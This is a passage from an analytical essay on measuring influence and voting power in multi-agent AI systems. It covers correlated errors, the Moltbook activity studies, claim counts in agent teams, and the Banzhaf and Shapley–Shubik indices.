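A hundred equally weighted agents with a correlation of 0.3 have an effective size of 1/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 3.3. Adding more agents makes almost no difference, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts that amount to 2.6 votes at a correlation of 0.3. Its main experiment tried to make the errors less alike by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, but this did not help.

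Correlation between the agents' estimates also makes the distribution of weights less important. If the estimates are independent, the group is equivalent to 3.5 independent agents with the committee's weights and 5 with equal weights. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 2.0 and 2.3.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extend the equal-weight formula to teams that contain several models, with one correlation inside each model group (ρ_in) and a lower one between groups (ρ_out). For any set of weights, the same steps give:

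Variance = σ²[ρ_out + (ρ_in − ρ_out) × HHI by model + (1 − ρ_in) × HHI by agent]

If copies of a model make nearly identical errors, ρ_in is close to 1 and the last term of the formula almost disappears, so the HHI by model matters and the HHI by agent hardly does. If different models also make nearly the same errors, the middle term shrinks too, and neither index is much use.

### Measured team sizes

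Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 AI agents that answered questions, saw one another's answers and revised twice. When all the agents were copies of one small open model, the team's effective size levelled off at about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on a set of mathematics problems. Teams that mixed three model families levelled off somewhat higher, at about 1.8 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice sets and 2.9 on mathematics. Results from teams of five or fewer predicted the effective sizes of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for the main model.

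These numbers measure how varied a team's answers are, so agents that agree because they are all right count as redundant. A team of five agents using a stronger model, which answered 87% of one question set correctly by itself, had an effective size of 1.02. Greater variety did not necessarily make teams more accurate. On the mathematics problems, teams whose agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's reached an effective size of about 6, compared with 1.8 for teams that debated, but their final accuracy was within five percentage points.

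A later study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), measured errors directly, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. Thirty copies of one model were therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent agents, and thirty agents with a correlation of 0.591 were equivalent to 1.65. By the formula for mixed teams, ten copies each of three models would be equivalent to about 1.4.

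The correlation of 0.906 arises because each question shifts every copy's answer in the same direction by a similar amount. The copies answered before any communication, so they could not have influenced one another, and apart from this shared shift, their errors on any single question were essentially unrelated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) similarly attributes the correlation between one model's samples in voting to some questions being harder than others. An effective team size therefore depends on the questions as well as the agents, and a different test could give a different figure for the same team.

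Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies had been unbiased on each question. Debate cut the spread of answers within teams by 93% but left the error they shared unchanged. The variance formula, if anything, overstates the benefit of pooling here, because it leaves out any overall bias. Most of the models overestimated on average, and pooling models that are biased in the same direction does not remove the bias.

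### Do different models count as different agents?

Counting each model once is not enough, because the evidence shows that different models also share errors. Kohli's nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391, and a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

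The evidence for counting agents by developer is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found higher correlation among more accurate models, so panels of better models may be less independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI systems that share weaknesses, cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. But Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish pairs of models from the same family from other pairs on their estimation questions. Family membership is probably a useful warning sign, but the errors still need to be measured.

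*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, proposes giving each model family one vote. In an ordinary count, a large family gets a vote for every member, even if its members make nearly the same errors and so supply only about one independent vote. If five models come from one family and two others each come from a different family, the five win every ordinary vote on which they agree. With one vote per family, the other two can outvote them. This method discards any independent information the members of a family have, and the paper's argument for it assumes that each family is right more often than not.

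The effect of shared errors on a vote depends on whether the agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that wrong answers to open-ended problems may instead scatter over many values, so the correct one can still get the most votes when fewer than half of the agents find it. Two panels with the same effective size can therefore differ greatly in how often they are right.

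## Using activity and attention as evidence of influence

The easiest way to score influence is to count something the system already logs for each agent, such as posts, messages, replies, upvotes or reasoning steps. Suppose the five committee members discuss a proposal before voting, and A, B, C, D and E send 9, 2, 5, 3 and 1 messages. Their shares are 45%, 10%, 25%, 15% and 5%, so the HHI is 0.30 and the effective number is 3.3. An outsider can often do this from public data, without knowing how the group makes its decisions.

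Some counts measure activity, which is what an agent produces, and others measure attention, which is what it receives from other agents. A comment counts as activity for the agent that writes it and as attention for the agent it addresses.

### When a count can stand for influence

An agent's influence through its messages is the number of messages it sends multiplied by their average effect on the outcome. Agents' shares of messages therefore equal their shares of influence only if the average effect is the same for every agent.

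Suppose one agent sends 80 messages, each with a 1 in 400 chance of changing the group's answer, and another sends 20, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The first agent sends 80% of the messages but has only about 9% of the influence, because its messages cause 0.2 changes on average, compared with 2 for the second agent's.

A count is a reasonable stand-in for influence if these conditions roughly hold:

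- The agents that decide the outcome read what the analyst counts, and read each agent's contributions about equally often.
- A typical contribution moves them by about the same amount, and towards its author's position.
- The count covers every route to the outcome, including votes and edits to the final answer as well as messages.
- Accounts with the same controller count as one agent.

Attention counts seem closer to influence than activity counts, because attention requires at least one other agent to react. But the reaction may be automatic, or it may be a rebuttal.

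### What the Moltbook studies counted

Studies of Moltbook's first two weeks show how much the result depends on which count is used. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses a snapshot from 2 February to map which agents had replied to which. Three studies discussed earlier cover most or all of the two weeks.

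| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 |
| *Social Simulacra in the Wild* | 27 January–9 February, five communities | 5,042 | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.84 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | Posts written; comments written; upvotes received | Gini 0.601; 0.926; 0.992 |
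| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | 17,417 | Number of different agents replying to each agent | Top 10% received nearly half |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Launch to 8 February | 38,830 that posted, 18,285 that commented | Comments written and received | Skewed commenting, no lasting authority |

Part of the gap between Moltbook's coefficient of 0.84 and the 0.47 that *Social Simulacra in the Wild* found on Reddit arises because Reddit authors wrote less on average, which lowers the maximum possible coefficient. The researchers included only authors who had written at least one post or comment, and the Reddit authors averaged 2.3 of these items each. Their coefficient therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/2.3, or about 0.57, which it would approach if a single author wrote everything beyond one item per person. Moltbook's agents averaged nearly 15 items, so their maximum is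 0.93. Moltbook's coefficient is 90% of its maximum, and Reddit's is 82%.

Moltbook was still much more concentrated by other measures. The top 1% of its agents, about 50 accounts, wrote 47.7% of the posts and comments. On Reddit the top 1% was about 810 people, who wrote 13.5%.

*Let There Be Claws* reports a posting coefficient of 0.601, which is low compared with the others but still overstates the inequality among agents that posted. Of those agents, 67.6% posted once and only 1.5% posted more than ten times, so their coefficient cannot be much above 0.43. The published figure makes sense only if the roughly 4,900 accounts that commented but never posted are also included as zeros. Without them, it would be about 0.41.

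Upvotes were far more concentrated than posts. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of them, and leaving out 16 accounts lowered the coefficient from 0.992 to 0.837. Early accounts also had longer to collect votes. The researchers could see only vote totals, not who had voted. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the sample had written anything. Either nearly all of its voters were accounts that had written nothing, or some accounts voted many times. Either way, the total is poor evidence that the post affected the agents that were taking part.

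The comment figures depend on how the researchers collected their data. *Let There Be Claws* includes 192,410 comments, with at most 100 per post and no replies to comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* includes 1,836,711 for almost the same period. The smaller sample probably understates how much the busiest accounts wrote.

In the larger sample, a few agents wrote a large share of the comments, but the comments received were widely spread. The ten busiest commenters wrote 42% of all comments, while the ten most commented-on agents received less than 2%. The squared shares of the ten busiest commenters alone add up to 0.025, so the effective number of commenters was at most 40. No agent outside the ten most commented-on received more than 2,841 comments, so the effective number of recipients was at least 600. The busiest commenter wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021.

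Hou and Ji found milder concentration than the upvote figures suggest, partly because they counted how many different agents commented on each agent's posts. A script that comments a thousand times on one agent's posts adds only 1 to that agent's score. Their result and the upvote coefficient of 0.992 can both be right, because being answered by many different agents and collecting votes are different kinds of attention.

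### Skewed attention without lasting authority

Attention can be concentrated every day without any agent having lasting authority. If a different agent receives all the replies on each of ten equally busy days, the HHI is 1 on every day but 0.1 over the whole period. Daily and whole-period indexes therefore measure different things, and neither identifies the leaders.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* scored agents separately for each day using PageRank, which scores an agent by the comments it receives and gives more weight to comments from agents with high scores. The top few agents' share of the total score dropped sharply after the first days and stayed low, and the leading agents changed from day to day. The study also reports that there were always fewer than ten dominant agents, but this is weaker evidence. It counts every agent above the largest gap in the ranked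 scores as dominant, so it finds at least one dominant agent even when the scores are nearly equal.

The results in *Let There Be Claws* are consistent with this. The highest PageRank share over the whole period was 0.0057. The HHI cannot exceed the largest share, so the effective number was at least 175. In the same dataset, 1% of accounts had nearly all the upvotes.

There is also some evidence that attention on Moltbook had little effect on agents' behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* compared agents' posts before and after they commented on another agent's post. Their later posts were no more similar in meaning to the post they had commented on than chance would predict. Agents also did not move towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most upvotes. When the researchers posted 45 requests for recommended accounts, notable posts or general guidance to the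 community, only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references to other accounts or posts.

These tests can miss influence. Comparing runs of posts before and after a comment is possible only for agents that post a lot, and the study found that the most active agents changed least. The researchers also removed any post that appeared word for word more than 1,000 times. Copying was common on the site, where Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1%. This copying could be the clearest sign of influence there, but it could equally come from one owner running many accounts.

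Holtz also found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. Such a comment may still have influenced a reader, but it is hard to justify counting it the same as one that started a long exchange.

### Reasoning steps in teams of up to 512 agents

Moltbook's agents had no shared task, so it is hard to say what outcome they were influencing. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) counted contributions in teams that had a shared task. They ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks from four benchmarks, and gave larger teams more work. In the main experiment, every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, with the same basic prompt. The researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other, for example by arranging them in a chain or connecting them all through one central agent. They completed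 about 98,000 runs in total.

The unit of contribution is a claim, which is any intermediate output an agent adds to the shared work. It can be a new proposal, a revision of an earlier claim, an objection to one, or a combination of several. Each claim is linked to the earlier ones it builds on, so the researchers could group all claims that descend from the same starting point. An agent's score is the number of claims it produced within a group.

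The last column of this table multiplies the published fraction by the size of the team:

| Agents in team | Gini | Effective number as a fraction of the team | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 26 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 93 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 328 |

As teams grew, the Gini coefficient almost doubled, so contributions became more unequal, even though the effective number of contributing agents rose from about 7 to about 328. Venkatesh and Cui write that this number decreases, but it decreases only as a fraction of team size. The figures are reassuring if the worry is that a large team depends on a handful of agents, but not if the worry is that many of the added agents do little.

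Team size and idle agents may explain some of the rise in the Gini coefficient. The usual correction for small groups raises the coefficient for eight agents from 0.20 to 0.23 and leaves the one for 512 agents at 0.39. In the largest teams, up to a fifth of the agents were idle. If the published coefficient includes them as zeros, the coefficient among active agents could be as low as 0.24. But idle agents probably don't explain the whole rise, because the top tenth of active agents also did a larger share of the work in larger teams.

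Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the top agent's share in teams of eight as 0.04, but the largest of eight shares must be at least 1/8, or 0.125. The paper also does not define its effective number, and the reported value of 328 is hard to reconcile with the usual definition, 1/HHI. In teams of 512, the top agent's share is 0.11. Even if the other 511 agents split the rest equally, the HHI would be 0.0137 and the effective number would be 73.

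A different definition of the effective number could explain the mismatch. Some definitions use entropy, which gives large shares less weight than squaring does, and could produce a value of 328. Averaging over runs with very different distributions could also explain it. If the table described a single team and used 1/HHI, its top shares would put the effective number between about 40 and 73. That is still far more than eight, so the effective number of contributors would still have grown, but 328 isn't safe to compare with effective numbers from other studies.

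The team's layout also affected how concentrated the claims were. The top tenth of agents produced 17% of the claims when the agents formed a chain, and 32% when they communicated through a central agent or could all reach one another. The agents were otherwise identical, so these "elites" owed much of their status to their position or an early start. The score measures how much an agent contributed, not what the team did with the contribution, so it doesn't show whether these agents had more influence on the answers.

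### Attention as opposition

*The Spiral of Attention* shows how an agent can attract most of the attention in a discussion without persuading anyone. Covas ran 32 sessions among language-model agents and gave one agent in some of them a disruptive role, either a Cynic who used emotional negativity or a Contrarian who raised logical objections. If replies had been spread evenly, each agent would have received 25% of them, which implies groups of four.

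The Cynic received 60.8% of the replies and the Contrarian 34.4%. The Gini coefficient of replies received, which has a maximum of 0.75 for four agents, was 0.385 with the Cynic, 0.118 with the Contrarian and 0.026 in the control sessions. If the other three agents shared the remaining replies equally, the Cynic's presence reduced the effective number of agents receiving replies from almost 4 to about 2.4.

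By this count the Cynic dominated the group, but the other agents replied to it without adopting its view, a pattern Covas calls "defensive mobilization". The Cynic had a great deal of influence over what the group discussed, because it drew six in ten replies away from whatever else the group might have discussed. It had little influence on the group's opinion, at least in the direction it argued for. A reply count is therefore a fair measure of influence over what a group discusses but a bad measure of influence over its opinion.

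An analyst who can read the messages can do better by labelling each reply as agreement, disagreement or neither, and calculating a separate index for each label. This would have distinguished the Cynic from an agent that was persuading others. Agreement still would not prove influence, because an agent that agrees may already have held the same view.

### The quiet final writer

Message counts can also miss an agent that decides the result. In the committee's discussion, E sent one of the 20 messages. Suppose the committee has to return a written answer instead of voting, and E's message is that answer. If E chooses freely among the others' suggestions, it decides the result. If it copies out whatever most of the others support, it has almost no influence of its own, though its share of the messages is still 5%.

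Some systems deliberately give one agent the final decision. *Social Dynamics As Critical Vulnerabilities That Undermine Objective Decision-making In LLM Collectives* (2026) examines a design in which a representative agent considers its peers' views before deciding. The researchers varied the number and capability of adversaries among the peers, and the length and style of their arguments, to see how these pressures undermine the representative. If the representative gives in to whoever argues longest, talkative agents regain some of the influence that the design took from them, and message counts become a more accurate measure of influence, though the counts alone cannot show whether this has happened.

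The same problem affects Venkatesh and Cui's scores. In their worked example, one claim proposes a line of reasoning, a second revises it, a third objects to it and a fourth refines the revision. The fifth combines the previous three into the final answer. If five different agents wrote the claims, each would have a score of 1 and a share of 20%, and the Gini coefficient would be 0, even though the fifth agent decided what to keep and might have ignored the third agent's objection.

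Steps that combined earlier claims were also rare in the largest 1% of claim groups. They made up only 8% of recorded steps there, while 45% handed out subtasks and 34% were objections. An agent could therefore build up a high score by delegating and objecting while others put the answer together.

The rare steps in which agents combined their work seem to have mattered more than their number suggests. The researchers tested a rule that made agents combine their work whenever too many unresolved branches had built up. Task success improved by between 2% and 12% relative to teams without the rule, with the largest gains in planning tasks where many agents could communicate. Counting every step equally would miss much of this effect.

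Counts are more reliable for ruling out influence than for showing it. An agent that sent no messages, cast no votes and wrote nothing that the others or the final answer used cannot have affected the result, if the logs cover every channel. A low count on one channel does not rule out influence, as E's single message shows.

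## Computing voting power from the decision rule

When a group decides by a formal vote, the voting weights and the quota are enough to calculate how often each agent's vote would matter. On the committee of five, A, B, C, D and E have weights of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a proposal needs 5 to pass. A has more power than its 44% of the weight suggests, while B has the same power as C despite having twice the weight.

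### Winning coalitions and swings

A coalition is a set of agents that vote yes on a proposal. It wins if its combined weight reaches the quota and loses otherwise. The committee has 32 possible coalitions, including the empty one, and 16 of them win: the 15 that contain A and at least one other agent, and the coalition of B, C, D and E.

A winning coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it lose. The committee has five of these: A with each of the other four agents in turn, and B, C, D and E together. This list fully describes the rule, but more than one set of weights can produce it. With weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 4, the same coalitions win, but the Herfindahl index (HHI) of the weights is 0.265 instead of 0.284. The HHI of the weights can therefore change even when the decision rule stays the same.

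Minimal coalitions are also useful where nobody votes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used them to study which combinations of user, AI assistant and reviewer could bring about each of 599 outcomes in coding agents. In OpenAI's Codex, giving the assistant full access barely changed what the system could do, but the share of outcomes the assistant could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. A participant's score for an outcome is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition it belongs to. On the committee, all five agents would score 1/2, because A can pass a proposal with any one of the others. The score would not reflect that A has four possible partners and E has only one.

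The standard voting indices reflect this difference because they count swings. An agent has a swing when the others' yes votes fall short of the quota on their own but reach it if the agent also votes yes. If the quota is q, an agent with weight w has a swing when the others' yes votes total at least q − w but less than q.

The four agents other than A can vote in 16 ways, and A has a swing in the 14 where they are not unanimous. B, C, D and E have two swings each, one when A is the only other agent voting yes and one when every other agent except A votes yes. B has no more swings than C, D or E because its extra unit of weight never changes the result.

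### The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik formulas

The absolute Banzhaf measure is the fraction of the others' voting combinations in which the agent has a swing. With n agents, it is:

Absolute Banzhaf measure = swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The normalised Banzhaf index divides by everyone's swings instead, so that the results add up to 1:

Normalised Banzhaf index = agent's swings / all agents' swings

The absolute measure is 14/16 (0.875) for A and 2/16 (0.125) for each other agent. The swings total 22, so the normalised index is 14/22 for A and 2/22 for each other agent.

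*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the absolute measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, who was thinking about votes in a world assembly. If everyone else votes at random, even a powerless voter is on the winning side half the time, so Penrose defined power as the amount by which a voter's chance of winning exceeds one half. That excess is half the absolute Banzhaf measure. This explains A's 94% chance of being on the winning side when all five agents vote separately, since 0.5 + 0.875/2 is about 0.94.

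Penrose's work was largely forgotten. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer interested in the principle of one person, one vote, reached much the same idea by counting the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome. His followers added the normalised version, which is convenient for calculating concentration but is no longer a probability.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had meanwhile published a different index in 1954. It imagines the agents joining a coalition one at a time and gives credit to the pivotal agent, the one whose weight first brings the total up to the quota:

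Shapley–Shubik index = orderings in which the agent is pivotal / n!

On the committee, A is pivotal unless it comes first or last, so it is pivotal in 3/5 of the orderings. B is pivotal if A comes first and B second, or if A comes last and B fourth. Each case has probability 1/20, so B's index is 0.1, and the same holds for C, D and E.

The index is also a weighted sum of an agent's swings. A swing in which s of the other n − 1 agents vote yes has weight s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!. On a committee of five, the weight is 1/5 when s is 0 or 4, 1/20 when s is 1 or 3, and 1/30 when s is 2. A has four swings with one other supporter, six with two and four with three, so its index is 4/20 + 6/30 + 4/20, which is again 0.6.

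| | A | B | C, D and E | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 each | 0.284 | 3.5 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.636 | 0.091 | 0.091 each | 0.438 | 2.3 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.100 each | 0.400 | 2.5 |

By both indices, the committee's power is more concentrated than its weights, and the gap can become much larger. If B gives one unit of weight to A, the weights become 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A can now pass any proposal alone, and the other four have only 4 votes in total, so they can neither pass a proposal nor block one. A is a dictator and has all the swings, so the HHI of power is 1. The HHI of the weights rises only to 0.358. Someone monitoring the weights would see a moderate increase in concentration just as four of the five agents lost all their influence.

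Voting power depends on the quota as well as the weights. If the committee keeps its original weights and raises the quota to 6, the numbers of swings become 12, 4, 2, 2 and 2. B now has twice C's power, because A and B can still pass a proposal together while A and C cannot. The HHI of the normalised Banzhaf index falls to 0.355.

With a quota of 6, A also gains a veto, since the others have only 5 votes without it. A single power score doesn't show this, but two measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971 do. As Felsenthal and Machover explain, an agent's power to prevent action is the chance that it could have defeated a proposal that passed, and its power to initiate action is the chance that it could have passed one that failed. With a quota of 5, both are 87.5% for A. With a quota of 6, A's power to prevent action rises to 100% and its power to initiate action falls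 to 60%. These measures would suit a group in which one agent is a safety reviewer, because a reviewer should usually be able to block proposals without being able to force them through.

### The voting model behind each index

Each index makes an assumption about how agents vote. The absolute Banzhaf measure assumes that each agent votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The Shapley–Shubik index treats all orderings of the agents as equally likely, but *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives an equivalent description in terms of votes. Each proposal has a level of appeal p, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and every agent independently votes yes with probability p.

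The committee shows how the two are related. For a given p, all four of the other agents vote yes with probability p⁴ and no with probability (1 − p)⁴. A has a swing in every other case:

A's chance of a swing = 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

Setting p to 1/2 gives the absolute Banzhaf measure, 0.875. Averaging over all values of p gives the Shapley–Shubik index, 1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = 0.6.

Under the second model, agents tend to agree because they all respond to the same p, and the votes of any two agents have a correlation of 1/3. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats voters as clones, and so assumes something about them that the decision rule doesn't determine. The objection is weaker for a panel of agents that are copies of one model, though copies may well agree more often than the second model implies.

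When agents approve almost everything, A's vote matters far less often than the Banzhaf measure suggests. If each agent votes yes 95% of the time under the same rule, the formula gives A a swing in only 19% of votes and each of the others a swing in 4%. A's share of the swings falls from 64% to 52%.

Napel recommends the Banzhaf measure for yes-or-no votes on proposals that come from outside the group, and the Shapley–Shubik index for decisions where the proposal adjusts to the voters' preferences along some scale. Voting on whether to accept a finished piece of code is a decision of the first kind, and setting a number, such as a budget, at the weighted median of members' preferred values is one of the second. If the committee set a number this way, and the agents' preferred values were independent draws from the same distribution, the group would choose A's value 60% of the time. For dividing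 a fixed surplus, Napel prefers a third measure, the nucleolus, which picks the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition.

### Calculating the indices for larger groups

The direct method, enumeration, checks every coalition. A group of 20 agents has about a million coalitions, which a computer can check almost instantly, but a group of 60 has about 10¹⁸, which is too many to check in ordinary use.

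A faster method groups coalitions by total weight. To find A's swings, the analyst writes a factor (1 + xʷ) for each other agent, where w is that agent's weight, and multiplies the factors out:

(1 + x²)(1 + x)³ = 1 + 3x + 4x² + 4x³ + 3x⁴ + x⁵

This polynomial is called a generating function, and the number in front of each power of x is the number of combinations with that total weight. For example, 4x³ means that four combinations of the other agents weigh 3. A has a swing when a combination weighs from 1 to 4, so it has 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 14 swings. Dynamic programming does essentially the same calculation with a table of how many combinations have each weight, updated as each agent is added. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the table also has to record how many agents each combination contains.

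For n agents and a quota of q, earlier methods took time proportional to nq to compute the Banzhaf measure for all agents, and n²q for the Shapley–Shubik index. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced these to n + q log q and nq log q by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform. With 1,000 agents and a quota of 10,000, the Banzhaf calculation falls from around 10 million steps to under 200,000, ignoring constant factors. Their Banzhaf formula divides by 2ⁿ rather than 2ⁿ⁻¹, so its values are half the absolute measure, and A would score 0.4375. Published Banzhaf figures are directly comparable only if they use the same divisor.

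These methods are fast only when the quota is a fairly small whole number. If agents vote with token balances that run to billions of units, the table needs billions of entries. Rounding the balances shrinks the table, but a change of one unit can make an agent a dictator, as it did on the committee.

The general problem is hard because it amounts to counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum in a given range. Kakimura and Terai cite proofs that calculating either index exactly is #P-complete, so a method that was fast for every set of weights would also provide fast solutions to a large class of other counting problems. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, found that telling which of two weighted votes gives an agent more power can be just as hard. A platform that changes its voting weights may therefore have no quick, exact way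 to tell whether a particular agent gained power.

Sampling avoids the problem by accepting some error. The analyst draws random coalitions or orderings and records how often each agent is decisive. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whatever the size of the group. That is precise enough to find a dominant agent, but not to measure minor ones. An agent that is decisive in one of every 10,000 cases on average may be decisive in none of the draws, or in three. Small shares of power are also hard to estimate in theory, since even approximating the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor is intractable in general unless P = NP.

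In some large groups, the analyst can skip the calculation and use agents' weights to approximate their relative power. Napel describes theorems under which the ratio of two agents' power approaches the ratio of their weights as the group grows. Among other conditions, the theorems require every agent's share of the weight to become negligible. If one agent instead keeps 51% of the weight, it has all the power under a simple majority rule, however many others there are.

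### Votes among several answers

Many AI systems ask several models a question and return the most common answer, with ties broken at random, rather than taking a yes-or-no vote. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) gives exact methods for calculating Banzhaf and Shapley values under this rule when every model has one vote.

The calculation needs questions with known answers. For each question, the value of a group of models is its chance of returning the correct answer. This is 1 if the correct answer has the most votes, 1/2 if it ties with one other answer, 1/3 in a three-way tie, and 0 if another answer wins outright. A group with no models has a value of 0. A model's Banzhaf value for a question is the average change in this chance when the model joins each possible group of the other models. Its final score is the average of these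 values over all test questions.

A model that votes for a wrong answer can never raise the chance of a correct result. At best it makes no difference. At worst it creates a tie with the correct answer or breaks one against it, so its value for that question is negative or zero. When there are only two possible answers, the values have a simple form. If n₊ of the n models are right, and K is the number of ways to choose n₊ models from n, then:

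Banzhaf value of a correct model = (K + 1)/2ⁿ

Banzhaf value of an incorrect model = −(K − 1)/2ⁿ

Suppose three of five models are right. K is 10, so each correct model scores 11/32, or 0.34, and each incorrect one scores −9/32, or −0.28. The Shapley values are 0.47 for each correct model and −0.20 for each incorrect one. Across all five models they add up to 1 because the full group gets the question right.

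These scores measure how much each model helps the group be right, which is different from its power over the result. In an ordinary two-way majority vote, all five models have equal power, so the HHI is 0.2. The Shapley values for this question give an HHI of 0.73, which would wrongly suggest that one or two models dominate. Negative scores commonly cause this problem. Averaging over many questions removes some of them, since a model that is usually right will normally have a positive average, but a weak model's average can still be negative.

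The older algorithms do not work here because they assume that adding a supporter never turns a win into a loss. With two possible answers, Sarpe and colleagues' method takes time per question proportional to the number of models. In their tests on ensembles of up to 150 conventional classifiers, it finished in under a second, while sampling sometimes took many minutes. With more than two answers, the time grows as a small power of the number of models.

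The values can also be used to choose which voters to keep. In one test, the voters were 22 differently worded prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Groups of prompts chosen by these values were at least as accurate as groups chosen by each prompt's own accuracy, and the best groups had at most 17 prompts. Using Shapley values to divide credit for tasks in general requires running the system with different members present.

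### Do agents vote independently?

Measured voting power can depend entirely on whether agents are assumed to vote independently. Suppose one agent has 30% of the voting weight, 1,000 small agents share the other 70% equally, and a proposal needs a simple majority. If each agent votes by an independent coin flip, the small agents' yes votes almost always total within a few percentage points of 35% of the weight. The large agent's vote then decides nearly every outcome, so its absolute Banzhaf measure is almost 1, although its Shapley–Shubik index is only 0.43. If the small agents are instead copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide every outcome and the large agent has no power.

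Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip assumption on real elections. If voters flipped coins, the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, state margins shrank only in proportion to n^(−0.16). Margins in American legislative elections and European national elections also shrank much less than the coin-flip model predicts. The chance that one vote decides an election therefore falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of voters, rather than to its square root, so the standard measures overstate the power of voters in large districts.

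The study attributes this to swings that move many voters at once, and a simulation supports the explanation. The simulation took the presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random among the states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts. The study is less informative about small committees with unequal weights, because it tests only the closeness of elections within districts and assumes that a district's power in the wider vote is proportional to its weight.

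The usual defence is that the indices measure the rule, not the voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) make this case in *The voting power approach*, replying to a different critic, the economist Max Albert. The designers of a voting system can give France and Italy equal power under the rules by giving them equal weights, but they cannot make the two countries equally influential in practice. To measure power under the rules, Felsenthal and Machover argue, the analyst should ignore everything about the voters and treat every combination of votes as equally likely. With 20 unknown voters, they say, it would be irrational to bet at the same odds on exactly half voting yes and on all voting yes, because the first can happen in 184,756 ways and the second in only one.

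Gelman and colleagues respond to this kind of defence. They accept that a rule for designing institutions should ignore passing political preferences, but they point out that a probability model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can give every voter the same tendency to agree with the others. They seem to be right, and the point is even stronger for AI agents. If the 20 voters are copies of one model, a unanimous vote may be the most likely result. An analyst who knows which model each agent runs on has no good reason to ignore that information when predicting how often an agent will be decisive.

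The defence does hold for comparing rules. However anyone votes, A becomes a dictator when it gains one unit of weight, and B's second unit makes no difference.

Replacing the coin flips with the frequencies of actual votes can give influential voters a score of zero. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, describes five voters who decide by simple majority and never split three to two. No single vote ever changes the result, so all five score zero, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them has any influence. Success rates don't solve the problem, because a voter with no power who shares a dictator's preferences will be on the winning side as often as the dictator. When agents vote alike because they share an owner or a model, it is more informative to count them as one voter with their combined weight and recalculate the index.

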